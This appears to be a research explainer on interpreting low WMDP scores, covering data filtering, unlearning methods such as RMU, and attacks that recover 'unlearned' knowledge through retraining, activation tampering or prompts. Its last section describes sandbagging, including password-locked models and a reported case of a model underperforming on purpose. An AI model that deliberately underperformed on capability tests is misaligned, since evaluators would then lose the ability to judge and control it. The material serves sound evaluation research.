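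Evaluators normally run WMDP as a closed-book test, which gives the model questions but nothing to look up the answers in. An open-book test also supplies a text that contains the answer.

| Route | Can a closed-book test detect it? | How to identify the route |
|---|---|---|
| Text read in pretraining | Yes | Train a second model without that text |
| Specialist text added late in training | Yes | Test copies of the model saved before and after that stage |
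| Fine-tuning | Yes, in the fine-tuned version | Test the original model too |
| Documents or search results in the prompt | No | Run an open-book version of the test |
| Inference from harmless parts | Only if the model makes the inference during the test | Let the model reason in writing and check its steps |

The first three routes all leave the knowledge in the weights, so a closed-book score can't distinguish between them. Inference is the hardest to study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved as harmless as an unsolved question.

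Fragments of a subject can also appear in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best evidence about the role of training text comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., ICLR 2026). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with text related to dangerous biology removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings, so any difference in their scores is very likely due to the removed text. Finding a relevant paper in a finished model's training data would be weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the same facts from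 other text.

The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion included many scientific papers and worked question-and-answer examples, which the team chose partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score.

The filter first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers. A small classifier then cleared the flagged documents it classified as harmless.

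The team's "strong filter" used only the list. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the late-stage documents. The "weak filter" treated the pretraining data the same way but added the classifier for the late-stage text, where it removed 4.96%. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total needed to train a model.

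The table shows the results for the robust questions, the cloze questions and four general tests: MMLU and three tests of reading and everyday reasoning.

| Training data | WMDP biology, robust | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

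O'Brien and colleagues give robust scores that vary by up to 0.7 points between parts of their paper, too little to affect the comparison.

On the cloze questions, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. The cloze test has 1,076 questions, so the standard error is about 1.3 points and neither score is clearly different from 25%. But on the robust multiple-choice questions, the same models were still nine or ten points above chance. After correcting for guessing, the score fell from 24% to 14% with the strong filter and 12% with the weak one, so at least half of the knowledge the multiple-choice test had detected remained.

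The filtered models clearly knew less than the unfiltered one, but the cloze questions probably understate what they knew, and the robust questions probably overstate it. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the cloze questions, only 11 points above chance, which left little room to measure a drop. The robust questions may still contain some cues to the correct answers.

The weak filter caused no visible loss of general ability. The filtered model's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and some of that loss may have been in the exam's biology and medical subjects.

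O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with two other combinations of the filters. All four filtered models scored within three points of each other on each type of WMDP question, so chance variation in one training run probably doesn't explain the drop. But the team filtered both the pretraining text and the late-stage text for all four, so these results don't show how much filtering each one contributed to the drop. Other researchers could test this with the copies of the models that the team saved before the late stage and has released.

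### Whether further training brings the knowledge back

To see whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on biology papers that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP. The training ran for 10,000 weight updates and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that WMDP scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the scores. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed much sooner.

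Some of the rise may not reflect new knowledge. In another experiment, the team trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. The models' WMDP scores often went up anyway. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that resembles biology writing helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test.

Ten thousand steps is many more than earlier experiments of this kind used, but it is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. They conclude that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the original result, because the filtered models had not fully caught up after 10,000 steps, but a longer run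 would still be cheap.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be collecting good text, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Researchers have already collected such text for WMDP's subjects. Text on more dangerous facts may be much harder to assemble, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

### Comparing open-book and closed-book tests

Filtering has much less effect on what a model can do with a text included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on the questions with and without the abstracts. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when both had them.

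Missing background knowledge may explain the small gap that remained. The team had told Claude to write questions that required both the paper and a solid knowledge of the subject, and a model trained on little virology would have less of that knowledge.

This test gave the model more help than a real search would, because the abstract always contained the answer. A real search may return irrelevant or contradictory pages, and the model has to decide which to trust. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person could use the search tool without the model. This limits the uplift a model can provide but may not eliminate it, because a beginner might need the model's help to understand a paper the search finds.

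Running both the closed-book and open-book versions makes a low closed-book score easier to interpret. If a model fails the closed-book test but passes the open-book one, it can evidently read and answer questions on the subject, so it probably failed the first because it lacked the facts. If it fails both, the closed-book failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the facts, because it may read poorly or its developer may have trained it to break down when the subject comes up. For a product with web search, the open-book score is also closer to what a user could get.

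O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit for closed-weight models, because a company could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only when the model is working for a trusted user.

### Whether the result applies to other tests and larger models

The terms on the keyword list came from WMDP's collection of papers, which includes sources for the exam questions. The filter was therefore well suited to lowering scores on this exam, but may have missed dangerous knowledge that the exam doesn't cover.

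This objection would be more serious if the list had been narrow, but it caught about one document in twelve and must have removed a lot of virology that WMDP never asks about. A fairer test would still use questions from an unrelated source, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Asking about the hazardous facts themselves would also help, since the effect on weapons knowledge is still an inference.

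Anthropic researchers got a smaller effect with a different kind of filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text and used it to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then pretrained pairs of models, one with the flagged documents and one without. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of one third of the margin above chance:

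$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter gives 46% on the full set of biology questions, where accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can perform well on sample documents but fail in training. They ranked their classifiers using documents that a language model had written, some of them as answers to WMDP questions. When they added the top-ranked classifier to the filter as a second check, the filter stopped working and the model's WMDP score rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the samples.

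O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training after the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72%. Research from 2026 suggests that filtering has a greater effect on larger models, although that research has mostly used even smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method kept each document but hid the medical words and phrases in it. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. Roland,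 Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, using text on virology and other subjects with both harmless and harmful uses.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of human language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made predictions about viral proteins worse, with almost no effect on predictions about other proteins. The damage was greater in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters. Most of it concerned one family of viruses, and the team found hardly any for some others.

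The filtered protein models also improved as they grew, but more slowly. Trained without any viral proteins, they made 36% of the unfiltered models' gain in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). They may have learned this from similar proteins in other organisms, since this version of the filter left close relatives of viral proteins in the data. Filtered models can therefore still learn more about a subject as they grow, even while the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

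None of these models is close to the size of a leading commercial one, though Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as "medium". Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more thorough filtering. A larger model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter missed.

### What developers disclose about filtering

Several developers mention filtering hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked. They think companies withhold these details to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. Casper and colleagues made the same complaint about model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models.

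For example, OpenAI reported in *gpt oss*, the model card for a pair of open-weight models, that it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.3% on WMDP biology in Meta's tests. The filters may have let too much through, or they may have been aimed at more dangerous text than WMDP covers, in which case the high score would not be evidence that they failed.

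In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained gpt-oss further to be as capable as possible in biology, and it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Casper and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that filtering gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. The paper doesn't settle the question, because outsiders can't measure how much difference the filter made without a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data.

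Reflection AI gives more detail about how it filtered Beam's pretraining data. It removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information, but did not filter for specific kinds of harm, which it left for future models. Beam's top score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is consistent with training on the relevant papers, but Beam differed from the other models in many other ways.

Developers of biological models have disclosed more. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The open version of the protein model ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins. Viral sequences are labeled in scientific databases, so these rules are much easier to state and check than a rule about "harmful" web pages.

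Without releasing the text it removed, a language model developer could still publish its definition of what to remove, the share of documents affected, and an estimate of the filter's errors based on a sample that experts had checked. It could also publish scores for two small models, one trained with the filter and one without, to show whether the filter worked.

### The cost to legitimate biology

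The keyword list removed a large amount of harmless text. In a collection of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects. That share was probably much lower in the real training data, where such documents are rarer. With the classifier set to remove only documents it scored as more likely than not to be on those subjects, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the list removed on its own.

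O'Brien and colleagues print some of the late-stage documents that even the weak filter removed. The examples include a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B. Others are unrelated to biological research, such as a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

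Losing medical papers like these would barely change scores on general tests. To check harmless biology, the team used MMLU's high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. But a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice gaps in those subjects. The finding of little or no general loss therefore covers school and college science and everyday reasoning, but not how useful the models would be to specialists. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of damage and found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

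A narrower filter would spare more of this text, but might not work as well. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the evidence that removing text on a whole scientific field can have lasting effects, while removing text on a niche topic has worked less well. If they are right, the filter works partly because it also removes some legitimate biology.

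Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical knowledge, hiding words did less harm to a model's knowledge of neighbouring biology than removing whole documents. Their largest models still lost a little of that neighbouring knowledge.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps the hazardous text and puts a marker before each dangerous sentence. The model learns to recognise this material, which can help it refuse dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones. But the knowledge remains in the weights, and users may be able to extract it by manipulating the prompt. Chen and colleagues raised this objection to earlier methods that label harmful text.

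Roland and colleagues' method directs much of what a model learns about each sensitive subject during pretraining into a separate, removable part of the network. A company could then switch off the virology part for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. With a part switched off, their models behaved much like models trained on filtered data, even after a small amount of further training on the missing subject.

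This works only while the company controls the weights. It would have to delete the virology part before releasing an open-weight model, and everyone would then get the version without it. A hepatitis researcher could put the missing papers in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them, but so could anyone else who had the papers.

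## Judging a low score after unlearning

Filtering can't help a developer whose model has already learned the subject. That developer can instead try unlearning and use WMDP to check the result, aiming for a low score. But some ways of lowering the score leave the knowledge in the weights or destroy harmless knowledge too.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues released the benchmark with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that its activations become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on other text.

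RMU needs two collections of text. The *forget set* contains the hazardous material. For biology, the team used the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity they used passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The *retain set* contains ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles. The team also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set but left them out, because RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common. Training on text close to the forget set risked teaching the model the hazardous material again.

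RMU adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

$F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages $x$ from one of them. Each passage has $|x|$ tokens, and $t$ is one of them. $h(t)$ is the list of activations for that token at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the same list in the original model. $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ is the factor that scales it. The double bars denote the distance between two lists. $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term relative to the first.

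Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, with $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. If a token in a virology paper starts with activations $(1, 2)$, the first term is their squared distance from $c\mathbf{u} = (6, 8)$, which is $5^2 + 6^2 = 61$. Training reduces this loss by moving the activations towards $(6, 8)$, whatever the token means. If a token in a Wikipedia article starts with the same activations, the second term is zero and grows if they move.

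An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. The team then found that a random direction did just as well. The method worked because it made the activations much larger, which seemed to stop later layers from processing them. RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

### The 2024 results

The table shows Zephyr-7B's scores before and after RMU. The last two columns give the scores corrected for guessing. The scores come from the revised questions and the simplified method, so they differ slightly from the first release's results.

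| Test | Before | After | Before, corrected | After, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 52% | 8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% | 4% |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 28% | 28% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 44% | 43% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 57% | 51% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 37% | 1% |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 33% | 32% |
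| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 53% | 27% |

RMU did much better than the three older methods the team tried. One of them, SCRUB, lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43 out of 10, while RMU reduced it to 7.10. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of ordinary chemical knowledge.

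The overall MMLU score fell by only one point, but it averages 57 subjects, and two of them fell much further. Zephyr lost nearly all the knowledge it had shown on an introductory virology exam and half of its knowledge of computer security. The larger Yi-34B model's computer security score fell even further, from 84% to 46%. A nurse or a network administrator would notice these gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU unlearned too much, and noted that a retain set of Wikipedia articles doesn't determine where unlearning should stop.

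### How much nearby knowledge should go

Some questions in WMDP test harmless knowledge, so a perfect unlearning method would not bring the score all the way down to 25%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions in which human raters judged 20 to be harmless. The model in that study had scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

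$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 44%, gives 28%, almost exactly its score after RMU. Zephyr probably didn't reach that score by keeping the harmless answers, because it lost so much of its knowledge of computer security.

Damage to neighbouring subjects is common. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the results on WMDP and on harmless neighbouring subjects: virology, college biology and computer security. RMU cut the WMDP score by 48% of its original value and the neighbouring scores by 28%. Four other methods cut both by between 55% and 59% and also badly damaged the model's general abilities. Three had almost no effect. RMU barely changed the internal workings of the larger Qwen3-32B, so a method's success on one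 model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

A researcher can judge how much loss is reasonable by comparing the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the hazardous text. *RA²* (2026) makes this comparison using O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models and 3,000 harmless questions close to WMDP's subjects. The reasoning is that the filtered and unfiltered models should answer these questions similarly, so if an unlearned model answers them very differently, the unlearning probably caused the damage.

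### Removed or only suppressed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had learned the date would have had slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date if the weights afterwards would be the same in either case, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

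$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the original weights and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers look for signs that the knowledge is still there. Li and colleagues first trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The team concluded that RMU had not merely hidden the knowledge.

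In another experiment in the same paper, however, Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was made from, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

Both results make sense if the knowledge is still in the weights. A probe can read only activations, which RMU scrambles whenever hazardous text appears. Later layers may still store the facts but receive no usable input. The retraining result doesn't prove this, however, because the forget set contains the hazardous material, and the model may have learned it again.

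Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ruled out that explanation for RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tested the unlearned version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, which scored 29.9% on WMDP biology. They raised the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, by altering the unlearned model's activations while it ran. They did not change any weights, so the model could not have relearned the answers. A small amount of further training on text unrelated to the hazardous subjects also restored most of the score.

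Their results also show that a probe can miss most of what a model knows. A probe that reads answers directly from the activations scored at best 31.8% on the same unlearned model, close to guessing, even though nearly all the knowledge was still there.

Łucki and colleagues gave another copy of Zephyr ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. Its score fell to 27.9%, and brief further training brought it back to 57.3%. They concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge. A different unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains a model to make the hazardous answers less likely. Light retraining on harmless text brought the NPO copy's score back to 52.7%, somewhat less than the 61.6% for the RMU copy. With more of the same training, all three copies recovered completely. NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

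### Testing whether knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test that separates recovering old knowledge from learning it again. They start with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply unlearning to all of the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining doesn't teach the model the remaining dates, so if it gets them right, it must have kept them through unlearning.

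Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP for this test because several of its questions draw on the same fact and others test skills. They also used historical dates and groups of MMLU subjects. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, then retrained each unlearned model and the original in the same way and compared their accuracy. When unlearning had left other abilities mostly intact, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy.

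That figure slightly overstates the recovery because the accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which is 42% of the original accuracy. A model with 88% of the original accuracy would score about 53%. After correcting both scores for guessing, it would have 79% of the original's knowledge, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

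Unlearning looked more successful when the team tested it on facts they had just taught the model. They fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people, then tried to make it forget them. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Facts from pretraining seem much harder to remove, so an experiment with invented facts can make a method look more effective than it would be on real virology.

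The test can miss hidden knowledge too. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some of the facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a wider range of methods, using eight to unlearn biology from Llama 3 8B. Unlearning lowered the model's WMDP score from 70% to between 24% and 32%. Brief further training brought back more than 30 points in every model that was still generally useful. With one method, TAR, the score rose only to 36% after further training, but the model could barely write fluently, so its resistance was of little practical use.

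### Newer methods

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to explain why relearning is so easy and to make it harder. They looked at the directions in which a model's activations change during unlearning. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and only a little along thousands of others. Existing methods mostly change activations along the few main directions, which many different texts share, so retraining on almost any related text reverses the change. They changed the loss so that unlearning ignores the main directions and acts on the rest.

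They combined this with two other recent techniques and ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on WMDP cybersecurity questions. The score rose from 25.9% after unlearning to only 31.6% after retraining, whereas with plain RMU it went from 28.7% back to 54.6%. Their model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 64.7% on MMLU compared with 65.1% originally.

The table compares results from three of these studies. "After recovery" is the best result each study reported for further training or tampering. The studies used different questions and put different amounts of effort into recovery, so small differences between rows mean little.

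| Study | Model and method | Subject | Original | After unlearning | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Biology | 64.4% | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, NPO | Biology | 64.4% | 29.5% | Fully restored |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, RMU | Biology | 70% | 26% | 57% |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, TAR | Biology | 70% | 28% | 36% |
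| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, best combination | Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar improvement in biology. After the same further training, Zephyr scored 63% if it had been through ordinary NPO and 36% with the new method added.

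These are real advances, but the people who invent a defence also tend to choose how hard to attack it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers retrained models that had undergone several well-known unlearning methods. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. They did not test Xiao and colleagues' method, which came out later. Until outsiders have tried hard to break it, 31.6% is best treated as the least that an attacker could recover.

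A model can also resist relearning because unlearning damaged its general abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 of their 12 unlearned models. RMU's score rose by 27 points, while the models whose general abilities had collapsed regained about one point at most. Ranked by that number alone, the collapsed models would have looked the most secure.

Unlearned knowledge can come back even without an attacker. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, storing each weight with less precision. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when models are compressed to four bits per weight. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task can undo unlearning by accident.

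### Looking inside the model

Better internal tests might detect leftover knowledge without any retraining. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks whether a supposedly forgotten name still appears among the words a model's middle layers are preparing to produce. The team ran it on 398 publicly available unlearned models, and in 85% of them the forgotten names were easier to find than in a model that had never learned them. Models that scored higher also recovered faster when retrained, although the test couldn't predict which facts would return.

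The team then trained models to do well on the test. The scores improved, but the models recovered more of the forgotten facts after retraining than before. The training had only hidden the knowledge from that test. The study used biographies of invented authors, so its numbers may not apply to WMDP, but the problem probably does. Anyone who adjusts a method until the WMDP score looks right needs a different test to find out whether it worked.

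### Models that stay on a company's servers

Most of these audits assume that the attacker has the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep the weights private, and said they were not addressing fine-tuning after unlearning. Those companies' users can't retrain the model at will. If a company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again before deploying the fine-tuned version. It can also give approved users, such as virologists, access to the original model, so the loss of virology knowledge needn't harm their work.

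RMU does better when judged by that aim. Che and colleagues tried five kinds of attack that only changed the prompt. The best attack on each of the eight unlearning methods raised WMDP scores to between 27% and 39%, far below what retraining achieved. The best prompt attack on the original Llama model reached 75%. A company that applied unlearning to its model would have made misuse considerably harder.

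But Li and colleagues had promised to remove the knowledge, so that a user who got past the refusals would find nothing. Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% by changing only the input. They needed the model's weights to find the right input, and an ordinary user wouldn't have those. The model's written answers were also often wrong even when its multiple-choice score had recovered. *REBEL* (2026) also reports using prompts alone to draw out knowledge from models that scored near chance on WMDP biology.

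If the knowledge is only suppressed, unlearning has to be compared with simpler protections. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) leave the weights unchanged. Their software compares each request with a list of forbidden topics and refuses if it matches. It refused more than 93% of WMDP questions in every subject and less than 4% of MMLU questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way to redirect Zephyr's activations as it runs, also without changing any weights. This lowered Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, below RMU's score. A company could reasonably use either system, but both leave all of the knowledge in place, which shows that a score near 25% is not evidence of removal.

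Tests on the weights are still useful for a company that never releases them. Che and colleagues found that further training recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack for 64 of their 65 models, and at least as much as a private prompt attack by the UK's AI Security Institute for 60 of the 65. Further training therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a better prompt might extract, whereas a failed prompt attack shows only that one approach didn't work. It also shows what a thief could recover from stolen weights.

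### What an unlearning claim should include

A developer should first say whether its method is meant to remove knowledge or to make it harder to reach, as Deeb and Roger ask researchers to do. Making knowledge harder to reach may be enough for a model on a company's servers, and the developer can support that claim with a serious attempt to extract the knowledge through prompts. For an open-weight model, a low WMDP score is almost no evidence of what someone could get from it after an afternoon of retraining.

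Besides WMDP, the developer should test the model in other formats, such as free-text questions, because a method may disrupt only the model's answers to the kind of question it was tuned on. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds questions that approach the same fact through several steps of reasoning, and requires that the fact not be recoverable through any of the questions, direct or indirect.

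The developer should also report a separate score for each neighbouring subject, and results from a test of fluent writing. An MMLU average is too coarse to show whether the virology score has fallen to chance, which vaccine researchers need to know before they rely on the model.

To support a claim of removal, the developer needs a relearning test on independent facts, with a wide search over training settings and preferably run by outsiders. The developer also needs to give two other models the same retraining for comparison. The original model shows how much knowledge there was to recover, and a model never trained on the hazardous text shows how much can be learned from the retraining alone. If the unlearned model recovers no more than the second model learns, removal is a reasonable conclusion. Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, but they can do it with small ones,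 and O'Brien and colleagues' models are already available.

The developer should check that the unlearned model can still learn a harmless new subject at a normal rate. If it can't, its resistance to relearning may just come from damage to the model. For an open-weight release, the developer should also compress the model and fine-tune it on ordinary data, as its users will, and then run WMDP again.

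## Judging a low score from a model that may be holding back

A developer that uses unlearning normally announces it, so evaluators know why the score is low and can try to reverse the unlearning. A low score is harder to interpret if the developer doesn't disclose what it did, or if the model gives wrong answers to questions it could get right. Both are forms of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model or its developer.

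### How sandbagging differs from other low scores

Suppose a town lets shops offer brewing advice from a model only if the model scores below 40% on a brewing quiz. One supermarket's model scores 30%, so the supermarket gets a licence. The model may know little about brewing. But the supermarket could have trained it to pick wrong answers whenever the prompt looks like a quiz, while still giving customers good advice.

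| Cause of the low score | Does the model have the knowledge? | What an evaluator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | The score rises only if someone teaches the model the subject |
| Refusal | Possibly | The model openly declines to answer |
| Weak elicitation | Yes | A better prompt or more room to reason raises the score |
| Unlearning | Often, in a suppressed form | The model also does badly on the subject in ordinary use |
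| Sandbagging | Yes | The model does better when it has no reason to hold back |

These causes can overlap. A developer is also sandbagging if it knows its unlearning only hid the knowledge but tells evaluators that the knowledge is gone. Developers could also cause hidden underperformance by accident, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute. For example, if training penalises only open refusals, a model may learn to give poor answers instead.

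### Who might want a low score

A developer has a motive to make its model score low if a high score would delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. An evaluator who runs the model privately and controls the whole prompt can rule out hidden instructions, but can't rule out that the developer trained the model to hold back.

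A model could also underperform to serve a goal of its own that it picked up in training. If it could work out that a high score would prevent its release, it might answer badly to avoid that. The goal need not be sinister. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed to remain helpful.

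### Evidence that models can and do hold back

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed that a developer could make a model hold back on tests of dangerous knowledge. They instructed some models to do badly on dangerous questions and trained others with a password lock, so that those models showed an ability only when the prompt contained a certain string. Both kinds of model scored low on WMDP while doing about as well as usual on harmless tests.

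Tice and colleagues tested a password-locked version of the small model Mistral 7B and found that random changes to its weights could raise its WMDP score to 3.12 times the original. Since no score can exceed 100%, the locked model must have started at about 32% or less. When the prompt included the password, the same changes barely raised the score.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) objects that experiments like van der Weij's don't rule out a mundane explanation, that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible". It compares research on scheming AI to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into behaviour they had prompted themselves. When a model answers wrongly on request, we learn that it follows instructions but not what it would do unasked.

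The objection is right about motive, but it does little to reassure an evaluator who distrusts the developer, because a dishonest developer needs only a model that will hold back when told to.

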